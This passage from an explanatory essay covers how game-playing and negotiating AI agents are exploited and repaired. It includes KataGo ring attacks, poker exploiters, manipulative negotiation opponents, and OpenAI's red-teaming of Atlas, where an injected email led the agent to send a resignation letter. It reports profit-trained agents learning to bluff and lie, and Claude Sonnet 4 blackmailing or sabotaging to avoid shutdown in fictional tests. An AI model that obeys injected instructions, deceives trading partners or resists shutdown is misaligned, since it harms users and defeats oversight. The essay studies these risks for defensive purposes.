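Programs can apparently acquire the weakness to ring attacks from human games as well as from self-play, perhaps because rings are rare in both. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, the ring attack had a 70 percent chance of success against the purely convolutional network and 24 percent against the one that alternated convolutional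 and transformer layers. The mixed design looks promising, but those 24 games came from an attacker trained against a different program, and Tseng and colleagues' defenses also did well until they faced a new attacker.

### KataGo in 2026

Wu told Go Magic that, thanks to the added examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, but he called the research problem "still unsolved". Rings differ in size, in the number of empty points around them, and in how they interact with other groups, and these combine in too many ways to cover by hand. A network seems to need examples of most of the variations, while people usually grasp the idea from a few.

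In the comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer also argued that an attacker has little reason to keep looking once it has found a way to win, so it will probably settle on one or two flaws and miss many others. If so, there are more weaknesses than the known attacks reveal, and a program that has fixed every flaw those attacks exploit may be only slightly safer against a new attacker.

KataGo has also adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its notice *Transformers are here* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published an attack on them yet. An adversary beat the earlier vision transformer, so the new design may not be enough to prevent such attacks, although the earlier program was much weaker and had far less training.

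In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone handicap in his favor and KataGo limited to 20 seconds per move. According to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, the deciding game was mostly a contest for territory, without fierce fighting in the middle. Shin needed a head start to win by playing good Go, while the expert on Wang's team could give KataGo nine stones and still win with a ring.

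### Exact figures and lower bounds

Training an opponent against a fixed program has become a standard way to measure exploitability, but it gives only a lower bound, because a better opponent might exploit the program more. Researchers can get an exact figure only by calculating the best possible reply to everything the program does. That is feasible in small games but not in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions.

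Two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, is small enough that a strategy's loss to a perfect opponent can be calculated exactly. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a strategy that loses about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand to such an opponent. The loss is so small that the opponent could play for a lifetime without being confident of having an edge.

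Their program learned by a form of counterfactual regret minimization. At each decision, it keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, and it chooses the alternatives with the highest totals more often. The basic method works through every decision in the game, including those that good players would rarely face, so it avoids the gap in coverage that ordinary self-play leaves, but it is very slow in large games. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, cite a study of the bluffing game Dudo in which one training pass, for a single pair of rolls with seven dice in play, took about four and a half days.

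No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has far more possible situations. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Bowling used a limited search to look for good replies to leading no-limit programs. Several of these programs had done well in competitions against each other, but they lost more per hand to the search than they would have by folding every hand. Those figures are lower bounds on the programs' worst-case losses, and they are high enough to show that the programs were not close to unexploitable. The search relied on shortcuts specific to poker, which is one reason Wang and colleagues had to train an attacker for Go.

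DeepMind used such attackers to train AlphaStar, which reached the top rank of human play in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. It trained a league of agents, including some called exploiters that were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, which then learned to defend against them. An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general, so it can try odd strategies that a copy of the main agent would never choose. Wang and colleagues think that leagues like this may produce more robust agents than ordinary self-play, but require more computation. StarCraft is much too large to measure exactly how exploitable an agent is, so even if AlphaStar's own exploiters failed, that wouldn't prove that every other opponent would.

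Dewey and colleagues trained exploiters against Solly, their agent for Liar's Poker. In this game, each player holds hidden digits and bids on how often some digit appears across all hands, and the others raise the bid or challenge it. Solly learned by self-play, using an algorithm designed to move toward an unexploitable strategy in two-player games. They froze Solly at various stages of training and gave each exploiter a million steps to learn to beat it.

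In the three-player version, an exploiter facing two copies of Solly earned about 1 unit a round when Solly had trained for 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 units when Solly had trained for much longer. An exploiter that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round. A larger exploiter did no better, which makes the estimate more credible, but Dewey and colleagues still call it a lower bound.

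Solly's two-player results show that an ordinary match reveals little about exploitability. Over 100 hands against elite players who had learned the game on Wall Street, Solly lost $4, with a standard error of $10, so it could have been better than they were or considerably worse. Over 1,000 hands, the exploiter, which used a small neural network, won $12 per 100 hands from Solly, with a standard error of $3. The same Solly won $9 per 100 hands from OpenAI's o3 model.

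Researchers have had similar trouble with fighting games such as Street Fighter. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers the exploitability of agents trained on FightLadder, a platform for these games. When Ding and others introduced the platform in 2024, they reported that, without human knowledge, it was difficult to train an agent that exploiters couldn't beat. Here too, an exploiter's success gives a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is.

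Training an exploiter takes a lot of compute, and each exploiter works against one particular agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less compute and needs no training. It searches for a varied set of situations where an agent does badly, which could help with attackers that settle on the first flaw they find. It can't show that an agent has no flaws left, though, since any search may miss some.

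### Losing with one fixed goal

KataGo prefers winning to losing, and two outcomes are too few to form a cycle of preferences that someone could exploit through trades. It lost because it misjudged a kind of position that its training rarely covered. Every attempted fix addressed its moves, training games or network design, and none changed its goal.

A defender of the coherence argument could answer that KataGo's estimates are incoherent even if its goal isn't. Who wins a Go position under perfect play is a mathematical fact, yet KataGo may put its chance of winning at 99 percent one move before it loses a ring of stones that it can no longer save. On a strict reading of the probability axioms, that is the same fault as doubting Fermat's Last Theorem. In both cases the remedy is to learn more, and KataGo can learn more about Go without changing its preferences.

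The first three steps from exploitation to coherence happened with KataGo. Researchers exploited it, its developer noticed, and he soon began repairing it. The fourth step requires the repair to make the agent more coherent in general, but KataGo's repairs didn't even carry over reliably from one ring of stones to another. A shopkeeping agent might respond differently, because nobody has given it a goal as clear as winning at Go, and training that corrects its mistakes could also change its goals.

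## How losses are repaired and what the repairs change

An owner who notices an agent losing money can restrict what it may do, add rules to its instructions, retrain it on the attacks that beat it, or train it to earn more in general. Restrictions and added rules don't change the model itself, but both kinds of training change its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Broader repairs are more likely to make the agent's preferences more coherent, but they can also change the agent in ways the owner didn't intend.

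### Limits and procedures

A limit restricts the agent's options without changing its judgment. Suppose the lamp shop's software blocks any sale below $12, the price at which the wholesaler takes lamps back. The customer with the forged recall notice can no longer get the lamp for $5, and nobody else can use a trick to buy one for less than $12, even a trick that hasn't been invented yet.

The limit doesn't help with anything else, and it doesn't change how coherent the shopkeeper's preferences are. A good haggler still gets the lamp for $13. Someone who brings in a radio and a clock can still lead a shopkeeper with circular preferences around the cycle, because swaps have no sale price. If the recall is genuine, the limit also loses the shop money, because the lamp is worth $2 as scrap and the shop turns down $5 for it.

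OpenAI offers limits of this kind for the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a browser in which the model can click, type and buy things for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends keeping the agent logged out of the user's accounts whenever the task allows. An injected instruction to forward the user's email then fails, because the agent can't open the mailbox. The agent also asks for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email. Another feature, Watch Mode, is meant to keep users in control while the agent works on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025).

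Procedures work in much the same way. The rule that made Claudius look up prices before answering a request improved its quotes without any retraining. An owner can move a procedure or a confirmation step from one model to the next. If anything, these repairs make the agent more deferential, since it now has to ask before it acts, whereas under the coherence argument it should become less deferential.

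### Rules written from past losses

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested how much an owner can achieve by adding rules to an agent's prompt. They first built an opponent to exploit the agent. In their main game, two players negotiate over how to split 100 points, and a private cost of 30 is subtracted from each player's share. If they agree, they gain 40 points between them, and if they don't, both get 0.

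The opponent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose instructions a search program rewrote over five rounds. In each round, the program wrote three variants of every set of instructions it had kept, tested them against the agent, and kept the four that earned the most. It selected only for profit, and nobody gave it a list of tactics or labeled any message as an attack.

Before the search, the opponent gained about 20 points a game, which is an even split. Afterwards it gained between 39 and 65, depending on the agent. At 65, the opponent got 95 of the 100 points. The agent got the other 5 and had 30 deducted, so it lost 25 points. It would have lost nothing by refusing.

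| Agent | Opponent's gain before search | Opponent's gain after search | Agent's gain without rules | Agent's gain with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

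The last two columns show results against the optimized opponent. The two players' gains should add up to 40 whenever they agree. For GPT-5.2 they add up to only 26, presumably because it refused to deal in about 7 of its 20 games. If so, it lost about 20 points in each of the other 13.

The opponent did well in the other three games too. In one, two players decide how much to pay toward a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 and lost 30, while the opponent paid nothing and gained 70. In a sealed-bid auction for an item worth 30 to both bidders, the opponent gained an average of 27 or more against three of the six models, so it won the item for almost nothing.

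The successful opponents pressed for quick decisions, claimed limits they didn't have, misdescribed the rules, or posed as someone with authority over the game. Most of these tactics are manipulation, though some are hard bargaining. An agent that accepts a ruinous split because someone misled it about the scoring has a false belief, but its preferences may be sound.

To repair the agents, Wang and Politi's team picked the games with the worst losses and gave the transcripts to the model that had lost them. The model summarized its mistakes as a short list of rules, which the researchers put at the top of its prompt without changing anything else. Against the same opponent, every model's average result in the splitting game became positive, and GPT-5.2 went from −13.1 to +9.3. In the auctions, the opponent no longer won for 5 or less. The agents still weren't good bargainers, since even 9.3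 is less than half of what an even split would bring.

Playing the same opponent again is an easy test of a repair. In Go, each retrained version of KataGo usually beat the attackers it had already met but often lost to the next one. Wang, Politi and colleagues ran a harder test, searching again for an opponent that could beat the agents that had rules. Their preliminary result is that the agents still did well in most settings, but a minority of cases needed more rounds of attack and repair. The paper gives no figures for this, so it isn't clear how much the new opponents could still take from the agents.

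Whether rules like these make an agent more coherent depends on their content. A rule to refuse any deal worse than walking away would make the agent's choices more consistent with a single scale of value in every negotiation, while a rule to ignore messages from supposed organizers would block only one trick. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two kinds of rule, and its reported results don't show whether rules from one game help in another. Either kind of rule improves the agent's choices only while it stays in the prompt.

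Some rules change how an agent bargains without improving what it gets. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Some agents got a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They understood it but tended to use it to please the other side. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's results improved and the seller's got worse. The researchers then required each agent, before every offer, to name something it would give up and something it wanted in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

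### Retraining on known attacks

In December 2025 OpenAI described how it repairs its Atlas agent's weakness to prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in what the agent reads. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to invent such attacks. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attacking model then revises its draft, often several times. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so access to it should help OpenAI find attacks before outsiders do.

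One attack used an email planted in the user's inbox. While writing an out-of-office reply the user had asked for, the agent came across the email, took its instructions as genuine, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the best attacks, focusing on those that still work. By the time it published its account, it had released one of these versions to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context, and other safeguards outside the model.

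A developer that attacks its own agents carries out nearly the whole sequence of exploitation, detection and repair in-house, without waiting for a swindler to find the flaw or a customer to complain about it. Nobody has to lose money for this to work, which removes one of the weak points in the original argument.

Retraining changes the model's weights, so the improvement doesn't depend on a rule in the prompt. It is harder to say how well the improvement transfers, because OpenAI gives no success rates for the attacks before or after retraining. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. Outside experts were blunter and called the risks "a feature not a bug", according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

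This process trains the agent to ignore instructions from strangers and keep to what the user asked for. If the training works, the agent becomes less obedient to attackers and more faithful to its principal. The process doesn't test or correct the agent's preferences among outcomes.

### Training a buyer on profit

Reinforcement learning on profit is a much broader repair, because it rewards anything that brings in more money. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer this way, using a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It haggled with a copy of the untrained model over 802 products from Amazon. The buyer had a secret budget and the seller a secret cost, and software prevented the seller from accepting less than its cost. After a deal, the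 buyer's reward was

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

If the customer in the lamp shop has a budget of $20 and the lamp costs the shop $12, buying it for $14 earns the customer a reward of 6 / 8 = 0.75. Paying the full $20 earns 0, the same as leaving without a deal. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. Sometimes the shop's cost is higher than the customer's budget, and then the customer does best by walking away.

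The buyer's behavior went through four phases:

1. Up to about the 12th round of training, it learned to open with lower and lower offers. The untrained model had opened close to its budget.
2. From round 12 to round 20, its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away. The rare deals were excellent, but the average reward stopped rising.
3. From round 20 to round 30, it raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals.
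4. From round 30 to round 60, it lowered its opening offers again but kept the seller talking for longer, and still closed about 90 percent of the possible deals.

One test item had a list price of $70, and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained model opened at $50, received a counteroffer of $60 and immediately paid $56. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and got the item at that price.

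The next table gives average rewards on 128 products that the buyer hadn't seen in training. The last three rows are for sellers that the researchers told to plead, insult the buyer, or refuse nearly everything.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model untrained | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, as in training | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.18 |
| Begging | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
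| Insulting | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.00 |

The training transferred to new products, a stronger seller and hostile sellers. However, the trained buyer closed only 75 percent of its deals with the GPT-5.4 seller, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91 percent. The hostile sellers also followed fixed instructions. Nobody trained a seller to beat this buyer, so the results don't show how it would do against one. KataGo also looked very strong until someone trained an opponent against it.

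Much the same team later trained a seller to bargain with several buyers at once, with too few messages to haggle fully with all of them. Ordinary models tended to fix on the highest bidder so far, while the trained seller learned to sound out the other buyers first. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this carried over to buyers with unfamiliar styles and budgets.

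Training on profit made the buyer more coherent in one respect. The untrained model went over its budget in about 10 percent of negotiations and the trained one in 0.1 percent, so the trained model's choices fit its assigned goal much better. But each negotiation concerns a single item, with a budget that someone else has set, so the reward never compares one product with another. A buyer that preferred a radio to a lamp, a clock to a radio and a lamp to a clock could keep these circular preferences and still earn a perfect score in every negotiation.

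Results also depend heavily on the details of the reward. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then raised the number of deals again but lost some of the gains in surplus. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish a sensible refusal from an acceptance at a loss, so the models learned to close deals. Such training could leave an agent easier to exploit.

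Profit may not be quite what the owner wants, either. In the survey behind *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, 180 people judged which of two negotiations had gone better for the buyer. Profit alone predicted their choices less well than a score that combined savings with how closely the purchase matched what the buyer had wanted. An agent trained only on profit might become very consistent in pursuing bargains its owner doesn't much care for.

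### What profit training does to honesty

When the trained buyer in the example above reached $30, it told the seller, "I can go no higher", although it had another $26 to spend. Nobody had taught it to bluff, but it received a higher reward when a bluff lowered the price.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured this effect in agents bargaining over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated the agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means keeping quiet about inconvenient facts without lying. Without any special training, five current models scored only about 1.0 to 1.3 when they knew both sides' limits and the other agent didn't. Despite their dishonesty, they usually got a worse price than the agent that knew less.

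The researchers then trained the small model Qwen3-8B to maximize its own gains. As a buyer, it moved the price in its favor by 45 percent of the available surplus, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. As a seller, it moved the price by 35 to 47 percent of the surplus, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With one method, the trained seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the untrained buyer, so the buyer lost money on the deals it accepted.

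Training on profit didn't make the agents any harder to fool. When neither side knew the other's limit, trained buyers became slightly more credulous, by 0.11 on a similar scale, in about ten separate training runs. The effect is small, but profit training would have to make buyers less credulous to also protect them from manipulation.

Training the buyer and seller together led them to settle on prices that favored the seller and to close fewer deals. In some conditions, their combined gains fell by up to 14 percent of the surplus. Their messages stayed bland and friendly while their offers went past the point where the other side should have walked away. The experiment used one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and a different judge might score honesty differently. It also measured honesty only toward trading partners, so whether a model that learns to mislead a rival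 would also start to mislead its owner remains unknown.

### Opponents that learn to cooperate

Making an agent greedier is one way to protect it from greedy opponents. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found another way in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In one of their games, two agents divide ten coins each round. The coins are worth 10 points each to one agent and 1 point each to the other. Each agent privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the draws determine which agent values the coins more, so the agents have to tell each other what they drew. If both are honest and the one that values the coins more takes them all, they average 50 points each per round. If both demand everything, they get five coins each and average (50 + 5) / 2 = 27.5 points.

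Ordinary reinforcement learning on each agent's own score led to greedy play in this game and two others, with every family of models tested. The researchers could also train an agent that always cooperated, but against a greedy opponent it earned 17.5 points a round while the opponent earned 50.6.

Their solution adapts a method called Advantage Alignment. In reinforcement learning, an action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than usual, and training makes actions with a high advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the other player. Leaving out the discounting of older rounds, the weight on an action is

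weight = own advantage + β × (sum of own recent advantages) × (other player's advantage)

where β sets the strength of the added term. Take β as 1, and consider an action that costs the agent 1 point and brings the other player 3. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the weight is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, so training encourages the generous action. If they add up to −2, the weight is −1 − 2 × 3 = −7, and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous while things are going well for it and to stop when they aren't, much like the strategy of tit for tat.

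Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points against each other, but still lost slightly to greedy opponents, 26.2 to 30.0. The researchers then froze these agents and trained a new opponent purely to get as many points as it could from them. It found nothing to exploit and learned to cooperate. The same procedure against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with its reasoning set to low, produced an opponent that lied about which hand beats which. GPT-OSS-120B went along with the lie and gave up its coins.

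This is better evidence of robustness than a win against attackers the agent has already faced, because the new opponent could adapt to the agent. But it is only one kind of opponent, with limited training, and the method is unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and an attempt with a different family of models failed completely. Piche and colleagues also found that their agents took some advantage of partners who always cooperated.

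These agents were hard to exploit because they had learned when to cooperate and when to stop. This is relevant to the coherence argument because the learning changed their strategy without repairing any inconsistency in their preferences.

### How far a repair spreads

Some research on alignment training, which aims to make models behave well, gives a clearer idea of when a repair stays narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional tests in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases.

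The researchers first tried to repair the model by training it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and showed it behaving well, but this lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the model discussing its values and ethics, the rate fell to 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent. But this training did little to improve the model's behavior in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included examples of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

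Training generalized much further when the examples showed a user facing the ethical dilemma and the model only giving advice. These examples look nothing like the test, yet they reduced misbehavior on it just as much with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent instead of 1 percent.

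The same team thinks it sensible to train directly on a problem when it is narrow, such as a single jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards). Most of the losses in shops and negotiations look narrow to the people who have to fix them. An engineer who sees customers forging board minutes will probably train the agent on forged documents, and should expect it to get better at spotting them.

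A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from a repair. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had been trained on different documents. The same profit training might therefore make one model a ruthless trader and another a firm but honest one.

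### Piles of patches or a general maximizer

On one reading of this evidence, exploitation will leave AI agents with more and more patches but no general improvement in coherence. Owners fix the specific loss they have suffered, and the easiest fix is usually a limit or a rule. Even when developers retrain the model, they train it on the attacks they already know about. Each patch can be useful, and an agent with hundreds of them may be very hard to cheat, but its preferences could be just as circular as they were at the start. The repairs that Anthropic and OpenAI have described for their own agents mostly fit this reading.

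The other reading puts more weight on training for profit. Instead of patching each loss, a developer can reward the agent for making money across hundreds of products, as Liu and colleagues did. Their buyer learned a general way of bargaining that worked on sellers it had never met, and it almost stopped exceeding its budget. If developers extend this kind of training from haggling to purchasing, investing and running whole businesses, they might produce something much closer to the expected-utility maximizer of the original argument. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' results suggest that it could also learn some bad habits during training.

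This second reading requires little exploitation. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer because language models bargain badly, and they didn't need a swindler to discover this. The push toward coherence came from engineers who wanted better results, and they would have had the same reason to act if every trader were honest.

Maximizing profit in a negotiation is also different from having a goal of one's own. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a single model to play both sides, it pushed prices down when prompted as a buyer and up when prompted as a seller. The maximizer in the original argument ranks outcomes on one fixed scale and has a reason to stop people from changing it, whereas this model switches scales when the prompt assigns it the other role. More training could conceivably turn the habit of making money into a goal that survives a change of instructions, but these experiments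 don't show that happening.

Researchers could test the two readings against each other with fairly little work. They could check a model, before and after profit training, for circular preferences among things it never traded, such as the jokes and moral dilemmas that Chawla and colleagues used. They could also check whether it still stops when its owner tells it to. None of the negotiation studies here ran either check, so it remains a guess that repairing a model's bargaining also makes it a coherent agent.

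## Being safe only from opponents with limited means

An agent that satisfied all four axioms would be safe from every money pump, including ones that no real trader has the computing power to find. No real agent can meet that standard in a complicated world. Keeping probabilities consistent takes computation, so an agent with limited computing power can't fully obey the laws of probability, as the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out. But its opponents also have limited computing power, money and time. An owner might be content with an agent that such opponents can't exploit, a standard that can be defined precisely in several ways.

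### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

The most ambitious of these definitions deals with beliefs about mathematics. Read strictly, the probability axioms make it incoherent to doubt Fermat's Last Theorem. They also imply that if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfectly coherent agent must be at least as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly put the probability of a 7 at 10 percent. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out to explain what makes such estimates reasonable.

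"Logical Induction" treats an agent's probabilities as prices. If the agent gives a statement a probability of 0.6, anyone can buy or sell, for 60 cents, a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day the agent posts new prices, traders place orders, and a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. A trader exploits the agent if the most the trader could have lost stays below some fixed sum while the most it could have won grows without limit. An agent meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

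Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. The trader then gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the agent. If the agent had raised the price to $1 on day 11, it would have lost only $5 to this trader, which the criterion allows.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Each day, the program adds one more trader from a list of all efficient traders. It gives the traders budgets, combines their orders into one, and looks for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the rules require every trader to adjust its orders smoothly as prices change. Between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there must be a price at which it does neither.

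This protection still allows large losses. A trader's weight in the blend halves with each place down the list and with each extra dollar of budget, so the tenth trader, with a budget of $10, has a weight of about one in a million. The proof limits that trader's winnings only to about $3 million. Someone could also set all the agent's probabilities to zero on the 23rd day, and the agent would still meet the criterion because one day's losses are finite, though they might be enough to put a real shop out of business.

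The program is incoherent every day. At any time it has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and it gives all the others, including infinitely many theorems, a probability of 0. Its beliefs become fully coherent only in the limit of infinite time, though they improve along the way. For example, when exactly one of several statements must be true, it learns to give them probabilities that add up to nearly 1, often long before it can tell which is true. No program can calculate in advance how long this one will take to become confident of a given theorem.

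So an agent can be safe from every efficient trader, in this sense, without ever being coherent. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their program impractical, and it only sets prices and doesn't choose actions.

### From beliefs to decisions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the idea to an agent that faces one decision after another and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. It also makes its own estimate of what it will get. The theory makes two demands:

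1. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a certain 60 cents and a bet that pays $1 if some very remote binary digit of pi is a 1. Standard decision theory assumes that the agent knows all mathematical truths, so it prescribes only working out the digit and choosing accordingly, which is no use if the calculation would take too long. An agent that meets the two demands learns to take the 60 cents, because betting on the digits earns only about 50 cents on average and any hypothesis that predicts more will prove wrong.

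The agent can meet both demands by holding an auction among the hypotheses for each decision. The highest bidder decides, pays what it promised and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small allowance lets them bid again from time to time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option always guarantees at least a certain reward, and the agent can easily identify that option, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. They interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. Refusing to trade usually guarantees that an agent keeps what it has, so a trader can't keep lowering its average forever. But the guarantee covers only the average. An agent that lost $1 on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have lost $1,000 after a million days, but its average daily loss would be a tenth of a cent and still shrinking.

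The theory also covers an opponent that can predict the agent, perhaps by running a copy of it. The opponent offers the agent a choice between 50 cents and a box, and puts $1 in the box only if it predicts that the agent will take the 50 cents. A perfect reasoner that knew its own choice would always prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the two demands learns that the box is empty whenever the agent chooses it, and takes the 50 cents instead.

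Oesterheld and colleagues describe these agents as "not based on expected utility maximization", though the agents do maximize expected utility where that is feasible. But the theory takes the rewards as given, as numbers on a single scale. If the shopkeeper with circular tastes recorded a reward every time it swapped a lamp for a radio, a radio for a clock and a clock for a lamp, it would collect high rewards and keep swapping, whereas it would learn to stop if the rewards were dollars. The theory therefore relaxes the demand for perfect reasoning much more than the demand for consistent goals. The same is true of logical induction, which measures every gain and loss in dollars.

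### Guaranteed loss per dollar staked

An owner may want to know how serious an agent's incoherence is now, which a guarantee about the distant future doesn't show. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) measures this by dividing the agent's guaranteed loss by the amount at stake. The total loss alone wouldn't work, because a trader can double it by doubling the stakes.

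Say the shopkeeper gives a delivery a 60 percent chance of arriving on time and a 45 percent chance of arriving late. These probabilities add up to 1.05. The shopkeeper will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the delivery is on time, and 45 cents for one that pays $1 if it is late. It spends $1.05 and gets back exactly $1, so it loses 5 cents whatever happens. There are two ways to express this as a rate, because the shopkeeper and the trader put different amounts at risk on the two tickets:

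rate of loss = 0.05 / (0.60 + 0.45) = 4.8 percent

rate of profit = 0.05 / (0.40 + 0.55) = 5.3 percent

The trader has to choose the stakes carefully, because if it sold two on-time tickets and one late ticket, the shopkeeper would pay $1.65 and could get back $2. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) shows how to bet most efficiently against someone whose probabilities are incoherent, when exactly one of a finite list of events will happen.

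A rate can be compared with a trader's costs. The joke-token market took 2.3 percent of every swap. If a ticket market charged the same fee, the trader would pay 2.4 of the 5 cents and keep the rest. If the shopkeeper's probabilities added up to 1.02, the fee would be larger than the 2-cent gain, so this flaw wouldn't be worth exploiting, though the shopkeeper would still be incoherent.

A low rate is reassuring only if the agent doesn't bet too often. If the shopkeeper staked all its money at the 4.8 percent rate 50 times in a row, it would have about 9 percent left.

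*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes using these rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics, the problem that logical induction addresses. A thinker could then be more or less incoherent about Fermat's Last Theorem, rather than simply irrational.

### Learners without regret

In repeated dealings, computer scientists and economists often judge a learner by its regret, which compares what it earned with what it would have earned by sticking to the best single action:

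regret per round = (total for the best single action − the learner's total) / (number of rounds)

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever its opponent does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews simple ways to achieve this. One of them, exponential weights, makes an action more likely the more that action would have earned so far. With three actions and payoffs between $0 and $1, the learner's expected regret is at most 6.6 cents a round after 1,000 rounds and 2.1 cents after 10,000. The method needs no beliefs about the opponent, so a learner can meet the no-regret standard without calculating expected utilities.

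The learner does have to act somewhat at random. An opponent that could predict every choice could make the chosen action earn nothing and every other action earn $1, and the learner's regret would then be at least 50 cents a round. The shopkeeper stopped losing money on lamp swaps by always giving the most likely answer instead of choosing at random, but the same fix would make the learner as exploitable as possible.

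Low regret doesn't stop an opponent from steering the learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves this with a small game. In the version below, each cell gives the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| Opponent's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
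| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

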